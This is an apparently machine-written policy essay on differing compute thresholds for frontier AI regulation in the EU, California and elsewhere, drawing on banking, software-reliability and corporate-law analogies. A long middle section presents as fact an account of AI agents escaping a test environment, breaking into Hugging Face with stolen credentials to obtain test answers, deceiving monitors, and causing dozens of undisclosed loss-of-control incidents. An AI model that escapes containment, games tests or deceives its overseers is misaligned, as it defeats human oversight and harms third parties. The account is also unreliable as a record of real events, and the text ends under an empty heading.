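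A difference in population can look like a difference in risk tolerance. The EU has about 450 million people and California about 39 million. If harm fell evenly on the world's population and each government counted only harm to its own residents, the formula would give California a threshold about 11 times higher than the EU's, even if both had the same tolerance for risk. Both thresholds would be too high for the world as a whole. The real gap is tenfold, but the close match is a coincidence, since California took its number from a federal order written for a country of about 340 million people. Still, because population alone could produce a gap of that size, the gap by itself is no evidence that Californians accept more risk than Europeans.

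Costs also cross borders, but ignoring the costs to foreigners makes a threshold too low rather than too high. Most of the leading developers are American, so Europeans bear only part of the cost of complying with European rules. In this model, a government that ignored nine-tenths of the cost because foreign companies paid it would set its threshold at a tenth of the right level. American critics of the AI Act could therefore accept the model and conclude that the EU is the one disregarding outsiders.

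Oates's theorem cannot settle this dispute because it applies only when one country's policy doesn't affect others. Countries could still sensibly follow their own preferences about harms that stay mostly at home, such as a fault in an AI system that runs a country's public services. But compute thresholds are meant for catastrophic risks, which are the least likely to stay within national borders.

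### Does disclosure make the difference harmless?

Defenders of divergence can reply that most thresholds trigger disclosure requirements, not bans. If California asks less of a developer than the EU does, European law still protects people in the EU, and everyone can benefit from what European regulators learn. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, gives some support to the premise about disclosure. It finds that four measures for frontier developers recur in these laws, and that the versions that passed in American states were modest and close to what companies already did.

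Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company supported the state laws so that disclosures could show what stricter rules should target. If thresholds are meant to provide this kind of evidence, many lenient jurisdictions can learn from the disclosures that a single strict one requires.

The reply allows another innocent explanation for the gap, which is that the EU and California may be dividing the work sensibly. Suppose the EU already oversees a model and averts 20 percent of the harm it might cause, and the same duties in California would avert only another 2 percent. California's r in the formula is then a tenth of the EU's, so its best threshold is about ten times higher, even though it cares just as much about harm and counts everyone who might suffer it.

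That arrangement relies on the EU staying strict, publishing or sharing what it learns, and having access to the model. A developer can avoid the European check by keeping a model out of Europe, and the Californian one too if the model is below 10^26 operations. Disclosure also prevents harm only if someone acts on it. The EU requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, which can make models safer for Americans too, but California's lighter rules do less to protect Europeans.

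Disclosure also costs little, which makes it a weaker justification for a high threshold. The less oversight costs for a given amount of averted harm, the lower the best threshold. A government that asks only for a short report has less reason to exempt developers of models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP than one that demands expensive audits.

The reply will matter less if governments attach stronger powers to their thresholds. Anthropic's framework includes options for stopping the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. A government can block a model only in its own market, so its people would still be exposed to what others did with the model abroad. A neighbor's higher threshold would then be much harder to ignore.

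### Do attitudes to AI predict the thresholds?

If thresholds followed national tolerance for risk, surveys should show Europeans more worried about AI than Americans and South Koreans. They show Europeans more worried than South Koreans, but not more worried than Americans.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a survey of more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries and a separate sample of Americans. Respondents were asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, a share that only Italy matched. The median across the 25 countries was 34 percent, and South Korea was lowest at 16 percent. A threshold based on these answers would be at least as low in the United States as in any of the nine EU countries surveyed.

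Ipsos, a polling company, asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous, and separately whether they make them excited. Its 2025 survey interviewed about 23,000 people online in 30 countries, so respondents in poorer countries tended to be more urban and better educated than average. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. The EU and the United States are therefore both in the more nervous group, though their thresholds differ, while South Korea is in the more excited group and has the same threshold as the American states.

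The 2019 World Risk Poll, which predates all the thresholds, asked more than 150,000 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Neudert, Knuutila and Howard's *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (2020) reports that 47 percent of North Americans expected mostly harm, compared with 43 percent of Europeans and 11 percent of East Asians.

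None of these questions measures tolerance for catastrophic risk very well. Someone may be nervous about AI because of jobs, deepfakes or schoolwork, and a person who expects harm may still think regulation would make things worse. Pew found Americans almost evenly split on whether they trusted their government to regulate AI. In the model, a worried public that doubts its regulators has a high L but a low r, and could reasonably want a high threshold. Pollsters could measure risk tolerance better by describing the trade-off and asking how many harmless models the government should examine to catch one dangerous one. The national polls also cover Americans as a whole, while the thresholds belong to California, New York and Illinois.

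Institutions and industries may explain national differences in AI regulation better than public opinion does. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a 2026 analysis of AI law in the EU, the US and China, attributes the differences partly to values, with Europe prioritizing fundamental rights and America prioritizing private innovation. But it also cites technology companies' influence in Washington, Europe's reliance on small firms, and each power's use of regulation in geopolitical competition. Only the values have much to do with tolerance for risk. The argument for respecting national choices doesn't justify a threshold that developers obtained by lobbying, even though it could match the public's preferences by luck.

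### The American dispute over 10^25

Since October 2026, Americans have also been debating Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's June framework, written mainly for the US federal government, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish risk reports at least every six months and engage independent evaluators.

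The financial test greatly affects which companies are covered, as these invented examples show. The model listed for each company is its largest.

| Company and model | EU | California | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and $200 million in AI research spending; 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | No |
| Large company with $2 billion in AI revenue; 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes |
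| The same start-up; 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes, with lighter duties | No |

Anthropic proposes a compute threshold as low as Europe's, but its proposal is more lenient than California's law toward a small company with a very large model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, also included a financial test, adding a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer.

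On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). The next day, David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the bill's compute threshold in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

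Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reports that safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak and that Anthropic was on the defensive. Their complaints were mostly about other provisions. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves, that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and that the bill would override state laws on frontier AI.

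Critics also argued over what Cimino called the risk threshold, the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic. The draft took its figure from California, which defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Mowshowitz writes that people worried about AI want this threshold lower and industry wants it higher. This disagreement is about tolerance for risk and has little to do with compute. Anthropic had combined California's definition of catastrophe with Europe's compute threshold, so its choice of 10^25 is weak evidence of how much harm it would accept.

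Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Amodei (2026) set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks objected that 10^25 is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. Rules meant for the most advanced systems would therefore apply to developers of much less capable ones, and rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than their smaller competitors.

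Sacks is right that a company no longer has to be giant to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. At a realistic 40 percent of its rated speed, an A100 processor would need about 22 million hours to do this. If renting one costs a dollar an hour, the final training run costs about $22 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The EU's law would cover that start-up, but Anthropic's framework would exempt it unless it also passed the revenue or spending test. If the bill kept those tests, "most of Silicon Valley" would have to mean large companies that had trained a medium-sized model. There are plenty of these companies, and more will pass 10^25 as computing gets cheaper, but they are not the small firms Sacks says he is worried about.

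In the model above, the best threshold depends on how dangerous an AI model is, and an AI model doesn't become safer because another is 100 times larger. If one trained with 10^25 FLOP could help someone make a biological weapon in 2024, it could do so in 2026. Anthropic's framework adds that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, which would call for a lower threshold even as the frontier advances. But stronger models can also help defenders. A software company that uses a leading model to find and repair its vulnerabilities has less to fear from an attacker with a weaker one. Distance from the frontier therefore matters more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

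Sacks also disagrees about what oversight can achieve. In September he argued for disciplining AI developers through product liability instead of an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). If the prospect of lawsuits already makes developers careful, oversight prevents less additional harm and the best threshold is higher. The EU has decided to use both oversight and liability, and its strict product liability rules start on December 9, 2026. Liability works less well for the largest catastrophes, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

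Anthropic and Sacks could therefore care equally about catastrophe and still disagree about the threshold, because they differ over how dangerous mid-sized models are, how much regulation burdens smaller firms and how valuable regulation is. Both also have commercial interests in the outcome. Their dispute within one country is at least as wide as the gap between the EU and California, so neither number can easily be taken as the American tolerance for risk. If Congress adopted Anthropic's proposal, the US would go from having no federal threshold to having the same one as the EU, without any change in how much risk Americans are willing to accept.

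## The case that several thresholds guard against a shared mistake

People disagree about whether 10^25 is the right threshold, and a government that has to choose a number now may choose badly. If every country adopted the same threshold and it proved too high, a dangerous model could go unexamined everywhere. With several thresholds, at least one regulator might examine it. Different thresholds would therefore offer some protection against a shared mistake, even if governments learned nothing from one another and all had the same tolerance for risk.

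The best-developed version of this argument comes from banking, where regulators had shared a rule for 20 years when the 2008 financial crisis tested it.

### Shared rules for banks before 2008

The Basel Accords are international standards for bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Regulators from the main banking countries agreed on the first accord in 1988. It required capital of at least 8 percent of a bank's assets, after weighting each asset by its supposed risk:

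capital required = 8% × risk weight × value of the asset

American banks faced these weights in the years before the crisis:

| Asset | Risk weight | Capital required per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Business loan | 100% | $8.00 |
| Ordinary home mortgage | 50% | $4.00 |
| Top-rated security backed by mortgages | 20% | $1.60 |
| US government bond | 0% | $0 |

With $8 million of capital, a bank could make $100 million in business loans, hold $200 million in mortgages, or hold $500 million in top-rated mortgage securities. The securities had first claim on the borrowers' payments, so they were safer than the mortgages as a whole, but much less safe than the rating agencies believed. Banks in many countries bought the securities, so they held similar assets and had little capital to absorb losses on them. When American house prices fell, these banks lost money, and many tried to sell at the same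 time, which pushed the securities' prices down further.

Romano (2014), in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, argues that harmonized rules encouraged banks around the world to follow similar strategies, so that the regulators' error contributed to a global crisis. In Romano's view, finance changes too quickly for regulators to know in advance which capital rule is best or which new product will be dangerous. Romano proposes letting countries depart from the Basel rules. Other countries' regulators would review each proposed departure, monitor its effects, and withdraw permission if it made the whole system riskier.

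Whitehead's *Destructive Coordination* (2011) extends the worry to standards that firms adopt on their own, such as standard contracts and widely used software. Regulators and firms like coordination because it usually lowers costs, but it also removes differences that would otherwise stop firms from all reacting to a shock in the same way.

Basel's defenders reply that the shared rule gets too much of the blame. American regulators introduced the 20 percent weight for top-rated securities in 2001, while the Basel Committee was still drafting its own version. Some of the worst losses were at firms outside the accords, such as the insurer AIG. Canada applied the Basel rules too, and none of its banks failed. *The Credit Crisis Around the Globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) compared large banks in many countries from mid-2007 to the end of 2008 and found that differences in national regulation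 were mostly uncorrelated with how well the banks did.

Canada had a second rule, however, which capped a bank's total assets at about 20 times its capital, regardless of their risk weights. After the crisis, the Basel Committee's third accord, published in 2010, kept the risk weights but added a similar rule, a minimum ratio of capital to total exposure, initially 3 percent. It did so because many banks had built up heavy debts while reporting healthy risk-weighted ratios. The committee responded to a shared mistake by adding a second measure to a single international standard.

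### A different number or a different measure

If half the countries had required 10 percent capital before 2008 instead of 8 percent, with the same risk weights, their banks would have had a quarter more capital, which would have helped. But those banks would have needed $5 of capital for $100 of mortgages and $2 for $100 of top-rated securities, still 60 percent less. Banks everywhere would have had the same reason to buy the securities. To make banks behave differently, countries would have had to set different risk weights.

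The EU and California set different thresholds, but both use training compute to decide which models deserve attention, so both will miss a dangerous model that needed little of it. Romano's argument would more strongly support a world in which one country used training compute, another tested what models can do, and a third counted their users.

A bank also differs from an AI developer because it answers mainly to the regulators of its home country, so different national rules can produce different kinds of banks. A developer that sells its models worldwide has to follow all the laws at once, so two thresholds don't produce two kinds of developers. A badly designed threshold could still push the whole industry in one direction, for example toward using less computation to train models and more to run them. Neither the EU's threshold nor California's counts the computation that customers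 use, so having both pushes developers the same way as having one.

### Why nested thresholds add so little

When thresholds use the same measure, every model above a higher threshold is also above the lower ones, so a group of thresholds misses exactly the models that the lowest one misses. If the EU's threshold is 10^25, California's threshold of 10^26 doesn't bring any more models under examination, and neither would a third threshold at 10^27.

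Independent safeguards behave very differently. Suppose three of them each miss 20 percent of dangerous models, and that a miss by one says nothing about whether the others will miss too. The chance that all three miss the same model is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent

Three compute thresholds that miss 20, 40 and 60 percent of dangerous models would together miss 20 percent, which is 25 times as many as in the previous example.

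Real laws are not perfectly nested, because they count compute differently and some have other conditions. South Korea's extra conditions only remove models from its law, so they can't catch anything that another country's threshold missed. The European Commission, however, can designate a model below 10^25 using criteria such as benchmark performance and number of users, so it might catch a model that every compute threshold missed. The American states' definitions have no equivalent.

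Even a modest overlap in what safeguards miss removes much of the benefit of having several. Suppose the three safeguards still miss 20 percent of dangerous models each, but half of those misses have a common cause that defeats all three. Together they then miss about 10.1 percent of dangerous models, including the 10 percent affected by the common cause. If only a tenth of the misses have a common cause, they still miss about 2.6 percent together, more than three times the 0.8 percent they would miss if they were independent.

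Software engineers have studied this problem. Some safety-critical systems run several programs written by separate teams and take a majority vote, on the theory that separate teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the theory with 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each wrote a program, from the same specification, to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program.

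Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 percent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 tests. *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that some students had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

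Legislators were less independent than the students, because several copied the American number. Europe's negotiators chose their own number but used the same measure.

Even a different kind of safeguard would need a test like Knight and Leveson's. A regulator could take 100 models that experts had found dangerous by examining them directly. Suppose a compute threshold misses 20 of them and a quick capability test also misses 20. If the two safeguards were independent, about 4 models would be missed by both. If 15 were missed by both, the capability test would add little, since it would catch only 5 of the 20 models the threshold missed. This could happen, perhaps, because small models that become dangerous only after hours of computation also look harmless in a quick test.

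Defenders of divergence still have a good answer to the nesting argument, which compares several thresholds with the lowest one alone. Countries negotiating a common threshold might not agree on the lowest. If they settled on 10^26, nobody would automatically examine models between 10^25 and 10^26. Separate lawmaking prevents one bad negotiation from raising every threshold at once. This is a reason for the EU to keep its threshold at 10^25, but not for California to keep its own at 10^26.

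### When compute misleads every regulator

The choice of number matters because a threshold can miss most of a leading developer's models. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold.

Anthropic falls under California's SB 53 if it trains even one model above 10^26 operations, so it may have to publish a safety framework. But the law requires transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents only for "frontier models," which are models above that threshold. If a Claude model below the threshold caused a catastrophe, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report the incident.

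The EU's threshold would cover the same models if they used at least a tenth of the American figure. In this case, the lower threshold probably covered models that the higher one missed, as one would expect from the insurance argument. California could have had the same coverage by setting its own threshold at 10^25.

This protection weakens as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months. If a dangerous ability first appears in models trained with 10^26 FLOP, then at the eight-month rate developers could produce it with 10^25 about 27 months later. Until then, a threshold of 10^25 would still cover models with that ability, even those that fall below a threshold of 10^26. After that,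 developers could produce the ability below both thresholds, unless governments had lowered them in the meantime.

Computation at use can defeat both thresholds without any delay. A developer can have a model produce many answers and choose the best, or let it reason for longer before it answers. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but might take only 10^24 with these methods. The smaller model would use a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. None of the three threshold regimes that Ansari compares, including the revoked American order, attaches any duty to computation at use.

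Ansari also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on three other ways to produce a highly capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of existing models, and expanding an existing model. How well these methods work depends partly on which earlier computation a law counts. A stricter counting rule could prevent some of them, but it could not address computation after training.

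Hooker, one of the critics Ansari cites, goes further and argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor steadily rising. Ansari, like Heim and Koessler, thinks thresholds are still useful for choosing which models to examine. But if Hooker is right, lowering a threshold may mostly add harmless models, and even the case for keeping the EU's lower threshold is weaker.

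### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two experimental models when AI agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. An agent is a program in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents got out of an isolated test environment and onto the internet. They reached Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

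According to California's legal complaint, summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they had been trying to get the answers to their cybersecurity test. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed signs for weeks that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

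Many people expected a frontier AI law to cover this sort of attack. But the state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The state could have meant the threshold for compute or the one for harm, and under the text of the act, the harm test alone could have excluded the attack.

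SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, or their theft or modification, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage)
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

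The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known, and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the provision on deception could have applied. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not escape, so the exception for tests might not have protected the company. But someone would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. The attorney general's later complaint alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior," which makes the state's earlier conclusion look debatable.

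The compute threshold may also have excluded the attack, since all four definitions require a frontier model. OpenAI doesn't normally publish its models' training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether these two had passed 10^26. A model still in training may also be below the threshold when it causes trouble, even if its developer plans to train it well past that point. But even with a threshold of 10^25, the state could have reached the same conclusion under the same definitions of harm.

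SB 1047, the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, had a definition of a safety incident that included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Lawyers could have disputed whether the break-in increased that risk, but SB 1047 would have been much more likely than SB 53 to cover it, with no change in the compute threshold.

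In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company wanted the act to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposal would also cover conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information, as happened to Hugging Face. It would apply even if the conduct caused no deaths and less than $1 billion in damage.

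It is harder to tell whether EU law covered the attack. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, which include serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. CSIS notes that deadlines under both the code and SB 53 vary with severity, but the code requires developers to report such a breach even if it injures no one.

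On the other hand, Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI described these models as experimental. Ansari cites a study by Pistillo that finds the Act applies to systems a company uses internally, with only narrow exceptions. Lawyers could therefore argue either way, depending partly on whether the models counted as new or as later versions of models already on the market. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July, because its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. As in California, the gap between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds probably made no difference, because the outcome depended on how each law defined an incident and whether it applied to unreleased models.

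California has since proposed changing much more than its threshold number. In September, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), whose opening recitals refer to AI agents working, sometimes collectively, to defeat developers' security protocols. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training as well as after release, expand incident reporting, and be able to order a dangerous model shut down. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

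None of the recommendations in the governor's summary changes the compute threshold. If the baseline standards actually applied to all AI companies, each would have basic safety duties in California regardless of the 10^26 threshold. Expanded incident reporting would more directly address what went wrong in July. In SB 53's findings, in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the legislature calls timely reporting essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety." A definition under which incidents mostly count only after deaths or injuries is poorly suited to emerging risks. The Carnegie Endowment also lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to achieve.

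### When a government repeals a law or fails to enforce it

A threshold can also fail because a government abolishes it. Having several legislatures set thresholds protects against this much better than having several different numbers protects against a bad measure. When President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, the EU's threshold stayed in law, and California, New York, Illinois and South Korea later enacted theirs. If the American order had been the world's only compute threshold, its revocation would have left none.

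The EU's duties for developers of large models did not apply until August 2025, so for about six months after the revocation, neither the order nor the AI Act required these developers to do anything because of their training compute. The AI Act would also have survived the revocation with a threshold of 10^26, because Trump had no power over European law.

Several authorities can also make up for weak enforcement by one of them. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported in September that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one for loss of control. If California did not act on such a complaint, New York could pursue a similar one once its law applies in 2027. The two states can use the same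 compute threshold and still have different officials, budgets and political pressures.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, did act over the Hugging Face attack, but under much older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models without proper oversight when it knew they were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the company's published technical reports and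 strengthened safeguards.

These general laws are closer to an independent safeguard than a second compute threshold would be. The state doesn't have to show how much compute OpenAI used, or that anyone died, so the gaps in SB 53 don't apply. But while these laws can support a reporting duty, they have weaknesses that would make it hard for them to replace one. The state generally has to find out that something has gone wrong before it can sue, and in this case it could start from what the two companies involved had disclosed. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation, although the state is also seeking court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

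The three American state laws are less independent of one another than they look. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. One act of Congress could also override them all, as Anthropic's draft bill would, leaving the EU and South Korea as the only jurisdictions of the five with thresholds in force. A federal law could instead set a floor, a minimum that states can exceed, and *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would do this. A state's law could then still work if federal officials neglected the federal one.

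SB 53 itself allows a smaller shared failure. Under the codified text reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least roughly as strict as the state's, and developers may then comply with that rule instead, even if it doesn't require any report to California. This would spare companies from reporting the same incident twice, but if the federal office ignored a report, California might never hear of the incident.

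## The case for one threshold: developers could choose the laxest jurisdiction

So far, developers have stayed put while governments chose their thresholds, but a company that dislikes one country's law can look for another. The developer of a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP has systemic-risk duties in the EU but would have none in a country with a threshold of 10^26, so it has a reason to prefer that country. Lawyers call this forum shopping. Governments that want data centers, jobs and tax revenue may then raise their own thresholds to attract or keep developers. If every country used the same threshold, developers could not find a higher one by moving, and governments could not use it to compete for them.

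A developer can move its computing abroad by renting processors there, without moving its staff. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes that cloud companies help governments oversee AI training, therefore treats international harmonization as a key step. Without it, developers and cloud companies might relocate, or move only their workloads, to places with lower standards.

Governments could end up with thresholds that none of them wants. In a simple example, two countries both start with a threshold of 10^25. If one raises its threshold to 10^26, it attracts investment worth 3 from the other, but the extra risk does each country harm worth 1. The country that moved gains 2 and its neighbor loses 4. If the neighbor then raises its threshold too, the investment returns and the extra risk doubles, so both are 2 worse off than at the start. Neither will go back to 10^25 alone,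 because it would then be 4 worse off instead of 2. Both would have been better off if they had agreed to stay at 10^25.

The example depends on investment moving to countries with higher thresholds. If none moves, a country that raises its threshold only adds to its own risk, so countries don't race to raise theirs.

### Delaware and the race to the bottom

The classic version of this debate is about American company law. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law governs the relationship between its managers and shareholders. Delaware has long attracted large companies and earns a substantial part of its revenue from their fees. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that states competed for this revenue by favoring managers over shareholders. He called this a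 "race for the bottom" and proposed federal minimum standards.

Roberta Romano, who later argued for diversity in bank regulation, replied in *Law as a Product* (1985). She built on Ralph Winter's argument that investors pay less for shares in a company whose managers can exploit them. Such a company finds it harder to raise money and is easier to take over, so its managers have reason to choose a state whose law investors like. Romano also found that share prices tended to rise around the time companies announced a move to another state, mostly Delaware, which is hard to explain if the move hurt shareholders.

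Later studies have not settled the matter. Robert Daines (2001) found that companies incorporated in Delaware were worth more than similar companies incorporated elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian (2004) found the advantage only among small companies, and only until the mid-1990s. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen (2003) found that states with more antitakeover laws kept more of their local companies incorporated there, which fits Cary's account better.

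Romano's reply applies poorly to compute thresholds. Shareholders can protect themselves because companies need their money, but the victims of an AI catastrophe may live in another country and have no dealings with the developer. Some customers and insurers will insist on a careful developer, but they have little reason to pay for everyone else's safety. If developers could choose their AI law as freely as American companies choose their company law, the outcome Cary feared would be more likely than the one Romano expected.

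### From company law to AI

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, apply similar reasoning to AI, drawing on the history of competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing. They expect governments and companies to face a choice between two dangers. Either companies exploit the differences between countries' laws, which they call regulatory arbitrage, or the market fragments because countries strictly enforce their different laws.

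In their model, as Lancieri and colleagues summarize it, a government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and the government can tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company that still finds the rules too costly can leave the market.

Companies can also stay and try to influence the government. Lancieri and colleagues think the French developer Mistral has partly succeeded in the EU, and that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator so thoroughly that it failed to enforce European privacy law. CSIS says the EU's member governments were reluctant from the start to impose duties on frontier developers.

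A single threshold might not stop developers from choosing the laxest jurisdiction. The Irish regulator was enforcing the same privacy law as every other EU country, so harmonization had not stopped companies from finding a lenient place. Lancieri and colleagues also warn that companies could bring about harmonization by persuading governments everywhere to adopt weak rules. In that case, a shared threshold of 10^26 might itself be the result of a race to the bottom.

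They think both a global regime and the worldwide spread of European rules are unlikely in the near future. They expect countries to protect their independence on matters such as computing infrastructure and to cooperate where it benefits them. Whether developers can exploit the remaining differences between national rules depends largely on what brings a developer under each law.

### What brings a developer under each law

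The EU, Californian, New York and South Korean laws apply regardless of where a developer is incorporated. A developer therefore can't escape them by reincorporating elsewhere, whereas a company can escape one state's company law by reincorporating in Delaware.

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) lists downloads, cloud services, chatbots and access through a programming interface among the ways to do this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

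California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, according to the text in AGORA, the Emerging Technology Observatory's archive of AI laws. The definition doesn't specify a location. Some duties begin only when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party, but the definition of deployment doesn't mention California either.

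Read literally, SB 53 covers a Canadian company whose only customers are in France. A court would probably require some connection to California, because the US Constitution limits a state's power over conduct elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. That decision supports California's power to regulate models offered to Californians, but offers much less support for regulating a model that nobody trained, sold or used in the state.

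Section 1425 of New York's RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, limits the law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could help the law survive a challenge under the dormant commerce clause, the constitutional doctrine that bars states from unduly burdening interstate trade. A large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York must file a statement with the state's new AI office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs.

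South Korea's AI law covers AI activities that affect the Korean market or Korean users, including activities abroad, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Large foreign companies without a local office may have to appoint a representative for the government to deal with. According to the International Trade Administration, this requirement applies to companies that meet any one of three criteria: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI-service revenue of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or an average of a million daily Korean users over three months.

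### One model, four choices

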